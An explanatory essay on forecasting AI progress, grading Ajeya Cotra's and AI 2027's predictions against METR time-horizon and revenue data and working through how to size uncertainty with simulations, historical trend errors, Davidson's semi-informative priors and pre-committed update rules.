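High revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that it can do their whole jobs alone. A company might pay a lot for an agent that makes its programmers faster and still need every programmer. So the revenue forecasts could be far too low even if forecasters were right about how much professional work AI could do alone.

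### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, but she reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, except FrontierMath, and had "completely bombed" the revenue question. She predicted about $17 billion, or 3.6 times the survey's starting figure. Had the survey started from $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $23 billion, so the low starting figure explains a little under half of her error.

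Her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was instead too low, and she soon replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours. Faisal reports a November figure from METR of about one human working week, which is close to her original 80th percentile of 40 hours. One outcome in five should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, so this result alone doesn't show that her range was too narrow.

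Her second guess may turn out too high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in early September, it will reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her forecast was for the longest horizon reported by then, so the result also depends on whether METR tests a better model in time. She had expected METR to add longer tasks, but neither guess allowed much for how they might affect the measurement.

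She also forecast combined annualised revenue for December 2026, with a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. In July Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course to pass $200 billion. If they do, her median will be far too low for the second year running, although this time the result will fall within her range.

Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August, from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

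| Area | 80% chance | Verdict | 20% chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
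| Making games | Make a simple story game | Probably done | Make one as good as an admired classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with software-checked proofs. Several people told her that agents still couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves, but she felt the prediction had been "beaten in spirit".

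Cotra's score depends heavily on whether the mathematics paper counts as done. If the year had ended in August, and the birthday party and the four-minute video counted as failures, her Brier score would be 0.22 with the paper counted as done and 0.16 without it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 0.16 on these ten predictions. She chose the tasks and graded them herself, with a lot of help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer on the birthday party was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer was that this probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards that answer.

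She notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The wedding task is the closest to a complete professional job, because it involves negotiating with suppliers and meeting a fixed date. She saw no sign that AI could do it, and she expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles. The faster pace on her list therefore doesn't show that AI is reaching professional work 30% to 50% sooner.

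### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, describes AI development in dated stages, so its forecasts can be compared with what happened over whole periods. In early 2026 the project graded the predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the change was happening relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a change expected in six months took a year.

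The table gives some of the results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

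When the authors averaged the grades by category, they found that actual progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less informative than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but it lowered the estimate by 10 to 20 points.

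The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model with superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve originally published, which contained an error.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for their forecasts. Little of this increase is evidence that progress sped up, because they had also changed the grading. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025, and they graded the effect of AI on research differently. The rise from 65% to 75% is no larger than the difference between the two ways of averaging the first set of grades.

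An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier because of this comparison. The largest error was about public opinion, since the chosen poll showed no rise in concern about AI. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was also counted as mostly a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

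The AI Futures Project's grade for AI's effect on the speed of software research was very low, at 17%, and readers argued over what it meant. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that the figure mostly reflected a revised estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, so they assumed too large a benefit for early 2025. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said it had put the benefit in late 2025 at about the level it originally assumed for early 2025.

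Outsiders disagree about whether AI is behind the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal tasks to argue that AI is far behind and falling further behind. Zvi infers from METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic that AI is several months ahead.

These two judgements rest on different measures. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, this would raise the overall pace of progress by about 45%. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%. So Anthropic may be ahead of the scenario on the measure that received the worst grade, even though agents elsewhere remain unreliable on tasks that take a person hours. That conclusion depends on evidence that Anthropic has mostly kept private.

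If events move more slowly than the scenario, that also counts against some authors' forecasts more than others'. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the authors said the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for how fast things would go. If that judgement was well calibrated, there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than the scenario.

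FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the project's timelines, published its disagreements on the same day as the scenario. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) predicted that the main developments would come much later. They argued that experiments take weeks or months, that companies might put consumer revenue ahead of automating research, and that governments would have more time to intervene. The 65% to 75% pace is slower than the scenario's, as they predicted, but it implies a much shorter delay than their forecast suggests.

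### How dates for general AI have moved

Most forecasts of general AI can't be scored yet, except those with the earliest dates. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judges the first mostly false and the second false. Forecasts that were too early are therefore overrepresented among those with known results. A median of 2047 may be decades too late, but that will become clear only if general AI arrives before then.

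What we can check is how forecasters have changed their minds.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median and when they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in surveys | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers, in surveys | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2031 (end of 2024), 2033 (February 2026), October 2032 (July 2026) |
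| Lifland | Superhuman coder, then automated coder | 2030 (2025), mid-2032 (December 2025), January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 (early 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |

The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between surveys one year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, but the surveys can't show how much of the change was a response to their release. Metaculus forecasters and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

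A good forecaster's dates can move both earlier and later. If they always moved earlier, anyone could predict the next change, and the forecaster should already have made it. The median date also tends to move a little later each year the milestone isn't reached, even without other news.

Comparing forecasts from different groups can exaggerate how much forecasts have changed. *Situational awareness, a two-year scorecard* says that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The first date matches the 2022 survey of researchers, but the second matches Metaculus, which is open to anyone and defines general AI differently. The scorecard also gives the median of the large researcher survey as 2040, but the published figure was 2047.

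Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's effects, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel both times how important AI would be in 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10.

Opinion has sometimes changed much faster than the measured trend. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. That winter Wiblin made a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at about the same fast rate since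 late 2024, and GPT-5, which many people considered a disappointment, was exactly on that trend.

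## How confident a forecast should be

Zvi reports that Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026. If one study can move a forecast by three years, the forecast needs a wide range. A forecaster can build that range by estimating how wrong each input might be, then check its width against how accurate similar forecasts have been.

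### Changing one input at a time

The worked example is a forecast of when AI will succeed half the time on software projects of a given length. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026 and uses METR's latest and long-run doubling times.

| Required length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 | 7 months |
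| One year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | December 2029 | 19 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | November 2031 | 30 months |

Changing the required length from one month to ten years moves the date by about two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one. Changing the doubling time moves it by 7 to 30 months, depending on the row, so the required length usually matters more here. The doubling time mattered more in the invented example at the start, where the required length varied only eightfold, compared with 120-fold here.

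Forecasters disagree widely about the required task length. In the forecast behind AI 2027, Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at the pace they assumed of one doubling every 4.5 months.

A full range has to allow for six sources of uncertainty:

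1. **The starting level.** The blogger ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human times could multiply or divide METR's horizons by 2.3, so Astra's could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.
2. **The slope.** METR's estimates run from 3.6 to 7 months, depending on the period and the tasks. Its confidence intervals are hard to use here. METR (2026) explains that they describe the effect of an entirely new set of tasks, whereas its January revision kept many of the old ones. A revised estimate can therefore lie inside the old interval and still be a large change.
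3. **The required level.** The example uses one month to ten years.
4. **The gap between tests and work.** METR's 50% horizon is about 18 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks. Some of that gap may come from how people estimate task lengths, so the range runs from no gap to 18-fold.
5. **A change in the trend.** Each doubling might take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.
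6. **The chance that the whole model is wrong.** A long time horizon might never lead to professional work, or something outside the model, such as a war, might stop progress.

The next table varies the first five while keeping the others at their central values. The central values are a 40-hour start, a constant doubling time of five months, a one-year project and no gap, which together give a forecast of January 2029.

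| Input | Values | Forecast dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 92 or 17 hours | July 2028 or July 2029 | 12 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 or 7 months | May 2028 or December 2029 | 19 months |
| Required length | One month or ten years | July 2027 or May 2030 | 34 months |
| Gap between tests and work | None or 18-fold | January 2029 or October 2030 | 21 months |
| Change in each doubling | 10% shorter or longer | July 2028 or August 2029 | 13 months |

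### Combining the inputs

The extreme dates in the table have no probabilities attached, and it would be wrong to add up all the differences, because five inputs will rarely all be at their worst at once. A simple simulation deals with both problems. This one assumes that:

- the starting horizon has a median of 40 hours and an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.3 of that;
- the required length has a median of one year and an 80% chance of being between about a month and about ten years;
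- the gap has a median of about fourfold and an 80% chance of being between none and 18-fold;
- the first doubling is equally likely to take 3.6, 5 or 7 months;
- later doublings are equally likely to get 10% shorter each time, stay the same or get 10% longer.

The starting level, required length and gap follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and all five inputs are independent. The model is simple enough to calculate the probabilities directly, without random draws.

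The simulation gives a 10% chance that AI could do professional work across a whole field by December 2027, a 50% chance by August 2029 and a 90% chance by mid-2033. The median is later than January 2029 mostly because the simulation assumes some gap between how well AI does on tests and how well it does at real work. The 10% date is 20 months before the median, and the 90% date is almost four years after it.

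Knowing one input exactly would narrow this 80% interval less than the table suggests. If the required length were known to be one year, the interval would shrink from five and a half years to a little over four. If the doubling time were known to stay at five months, the interval would shrink to three and a half years. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters so much when the inputs are combined because it affects every doubling, including the extra ones that a high requirement or a wide gap adds.

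Treating the required level and the pace of doublings as independent probably makes the range too narrow. Someone who agrees with Steve Newman that large projects need skills that small ones don't teach should expect both a high required level and slower doublings later on. Someone who thinks long projects are bundles of short tasks should expect a low required level and faster doublings later on.

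None of this includes the sixth source of uncertainty, the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose that chance is 20% and that, if the model is wrong, AI doesn't reach the milestone before 2060. The 10% date then moves only to February 2028 and the median to April 2030, but the 90% date moves past 2060, as it would with any chance of failure above 10%. An 80% interval that ends in 2033 therefore implies that the forecaster is at least 90% sure of having the right kind of model.

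### How errors grow with distance

The simulation's ranges are still guesses. A forecaster can compare them with the errors that people would have made by extending other technology trends.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 53 improving technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

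Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a permanent random shock. Later costs start from the new position, so forecast errors build up even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. Under an ordinary fitted line, by contrast, the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

The forecaster also has to estimate that rate from limited data. The model's expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

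(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term in the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and τ² ÷ m comes from error in the estimated slope. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks.

With five years of data, the typical error is 1.5 times an ordinary yearly shock one year ahead, 4.5 times five years ahead, and 7.7 times ten years ahead. The two terms in the bracket are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and for longer forecasts most of the error comes from the slope.

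The formula matched how errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and DNA sequencing had the fastest improvement and the largest shocks. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, but even with 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

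The series behind AI forecasts are much shorter. METR's faster trend starts in 2024, so it has fewer than three yearly changes, too few for the formula, which requires more than three. Using half-year steps gives about five changes since 2024 and about 15 since 2019. Assuming an ordinary half-yearly shock is half a doubling, the typical errors are as follows.

| Distance ahead | Trend fitted since 2024 | Trend fitted since 2019 |
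|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.8 doublings | 0.6 doublings |
| Two and a half years | 2.2 doublings | 1.4 doublings |
| Five years | 3.9 doublings | 2.2 doublings |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the errors in the middle column come to about 3, 8 and 14 months. Persistent shocks would make them about 40% larger. These errors account only for extending the trend, so the forecaster still has to add uncertainty about the required level and the gap.

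Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested, even though some of the technologies had abrupt changes of trend. This is a reason not to rely entirely on the years since 2024. The time horizon grew from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to Astra's 40 hours seven and a half years later, which is about 16 doublings, or one every 5.6 months. The simulation's central value of five months is between that figure and METR's latest one. Reasoning models may have changed the rate for good, which would make the early years misleading, but a forecaster has to be fairly sure of this to leave those years out.

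Another possible remedy is to forecast from whatever drives progress instead of from calendar time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production rises. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If the same is true of AI, forecasting from compute instead of dates would barely narrow the range, and agreement between the two kinds of forecast would be weak evidence that either is right.

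### A check that uses no trend

In Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Tom Davidson considers what someone should believe about the date of general AI before looking at any measure of AI capability. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counts attempts to build it from 1956, when the field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College.

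Epoch AI explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every year without success is evidence that this chance is low. Suppose someone in 1956 gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance. In the simplest version, each failure adds one to the 300, so after 70 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of at least one success in the ten years to 2036 is then 2.6%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 5.6%.

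The starting chance is the weakest part of the method, because there is no first attempt at general AI to measure it from. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) narrows it down by comparing general AI with other ambitious research goals and technologies, which is why Davidson calls the priors semi-informative. He also tried counting trials in researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years. This gives more weight to years of rapid growth but requires a forecast of that growth, so only the calendar version avoids trends altogether. His central estimate is about an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, and other plausible inputs give 1% to 18%.

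The simulation gives a 97% chance by the end of 2036. Its milestone is much narrower than Davidson's, covering only year-long software projects, but most of the difference from Davidson's 8% comes from the trend. A forecaster who is 80% sure of the trend model and otherwise falls back on Davidson's figure should say 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 8%, or about 79%. One who is only 50% sure should say about 53%. Over ten years, confidence in the model affects the answer far more than the choice between doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months.

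Davidson produced the figure in 2021 and deliberately ignored what AI can do, so it would be a poor forecast by itself. It is still useful for showing how much of a confident forecast depends on the trend.

### Why the likeliest year comes before the median

In the simulation, the most likely year (the mode) is 2028, the median is August 2029 and the mean is April 2030. Half the probability falls on each side of the median. The mean is the average of all the dates, so a few very late ones make it later. When a distribution has a long late tail, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean. If there is any chance that AI never reaches the milestone, there is no meaningful mean, so forecasters of AI usually quote the median.

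The title of AI 2027 caused a dispute about how confident a forecast should be. When the AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, the accompanying forecast gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of early 2028. One critic found it odd that the project had named a forecast after a year it expected to pass without the event, and argued that the warning would lose its credibility just before people needed it.

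The reply was that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for every author, and that each gave at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then. That year had also been Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. He later pushed his median to a later date, but the group kept 2027 because changing the story would have taken a lot of work and they thought 2027 was about as justified as 2028.

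Both sides have a point. A story has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a sensible choice, but even that year can be unlikely. In the simulation, 2028 has a 24% chance and 2029 has a 23% chance. A reader who mistakes the year in the title for the median forecast will prepare for a date that the authors thought was probably too early.

### Model output and overall judgement

The same forecast reported what its models produced separately from what the forecasters believed. The table gives medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

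| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The "benchmarks and gaps" model first forecasts when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median for working without tests was 6 months, and he added 5.5 months for unforeseen gaps. His medians for all the gaps sum to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, while the FutureSearch forecasters' medians sum to almost 75 months.

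The forecasters' overall judgements are all one to three years later than the models' medians, because the forecasters adjusted for influences that the models left out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Critics can test each input to a model, as the physicist who went through this one's code did, but they can't test a judgement in the same way. Still, a forecaster who reports only the model's output is claiming that nothing outside the model matters. If forecasters publish both and explain the difference, readers can accept the model and reject the adjustment, or the reverse.

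In November 2026, the group's later model turned out to have forecast progress that was too slow. Lifland and colleagues read METR's study as showing that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

A surprise of that size should lower confidence in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing it, the probability that the model is right falls to

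(0.8 × 4%) ÷ (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%) = 35%

Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This approach treats the surprising estimate as evidence about the inputs and assumes that the model's structure is sound. They looked for mistakes in the structure but reached no strong conclusions.

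They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, extending the share of work that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These dates agree well, but the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data. If Anthropic's recent pace is unusual or METR has misread it, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

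### Precise dates and vague ones

Farmer and Lafond warn that forecasts that give a single figure can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. A government that plans for August 2029 may be unprepared in 2028 and may have lost interest by 2031. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners do for a war they consider unlikely. Zvi likewise thinks a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay manageable beyond 2027, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year.

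The argument for precision is that nobody can check a vague forecast. "Advanced AI may arrive within a few years" is compatible with almost any outcome. AI 2027 was much easier to check because it included a curve of predicted time horizons. Soon after METR published its results for GPT-5, readers in a discussion thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared them with that curve. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and the curve showed about four hours by the end of that year.

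A forecaster can be precise by giving probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance by December 2027, 50% by August 2029 and 90% by mid-2033. This gives critics something to check without encouraging anyone to plan for a single month. Such a forecast can still take years to prove wrong, so the forecaster should also publish the nearer results that the same model predicts. For instance, with a five-month doubling time, the best time horizon should be about 210 hours in September 2027.

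### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Zvi argues that many people who changed their forecast dates in November were making up for earlier failures to update. AI companies had been describing faster progress for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. Writing down expected results in advance makes it harder to put off updating, because the forecaster can't decide afterwards that a result was unsurprising.

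Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long timelines if AI completes multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both conditions need more exact definitions. Ryan Greenblatt's agents have already done months of useful work on easily checked software with occasional help, so whether AI has met the first condition depends on what counts as a project and how much help is allowed.

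The forecaster also needs to decide how much each trigger changes the forecast. The table starts from the simulation's central values, including the fourfold gap, which give November 2029 for one-year projects. One year of results is partly noise, so the doubling time and the required length each move about halfway towards the value that the result suggests. Halfway is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance prevents the forecaster from picking a convenient weight later.

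| Result by September 2027 | New assumption | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Best time horizon is about 400 hours | Doubling time of 4.3 months from 400 hours | 8 months earlier |
| Best time horizon is about 130 hours | Doubling time of 6 months from 130 hours | 9 months later |
| Gap on OpenAI's own tasks halves | Gap of about twofold | 5 months earlier |
| Gap on OpenAI's own tasks doubles | Gap of about eightfold | 5 months later |
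| Agents finish half of a set of six-month projects by splitting them into 80-hour tasks | Required level of 400 hours | 12 months earlier |
| Agents with a 400-hour horizon fail nearly all such projects | Required level of 6,300 hours | 8 months later |
| All leading companies stop development for six months | Same inputs, later start | 6 months later |

The forecaster should also say how likely each result is. If the only possible results are a 400-hour horizon and a 130-hour one, and the first seems twice as likely, the forecast will move more than two months earlier on average, so the forecaster should make that change now.

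When a forecaster moves the date, an itemised explanation shows whether the evidence or the forecaster's opinion changed. In *q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed his reasons. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the required time horizon from three years to one. A reader who finds that last change too subjective can reverse it and recalculate the date.

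The rules should also specify the version of each measure. METR changed its tasks in January and November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November report that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the tasks change again before September 2027, a 400-hour horizon might be due more to the new tasks than to better models. In that case, the forecaster should compare models that METR has tested on both the old and new tasks, and correct for the difference before changing the forecast date.
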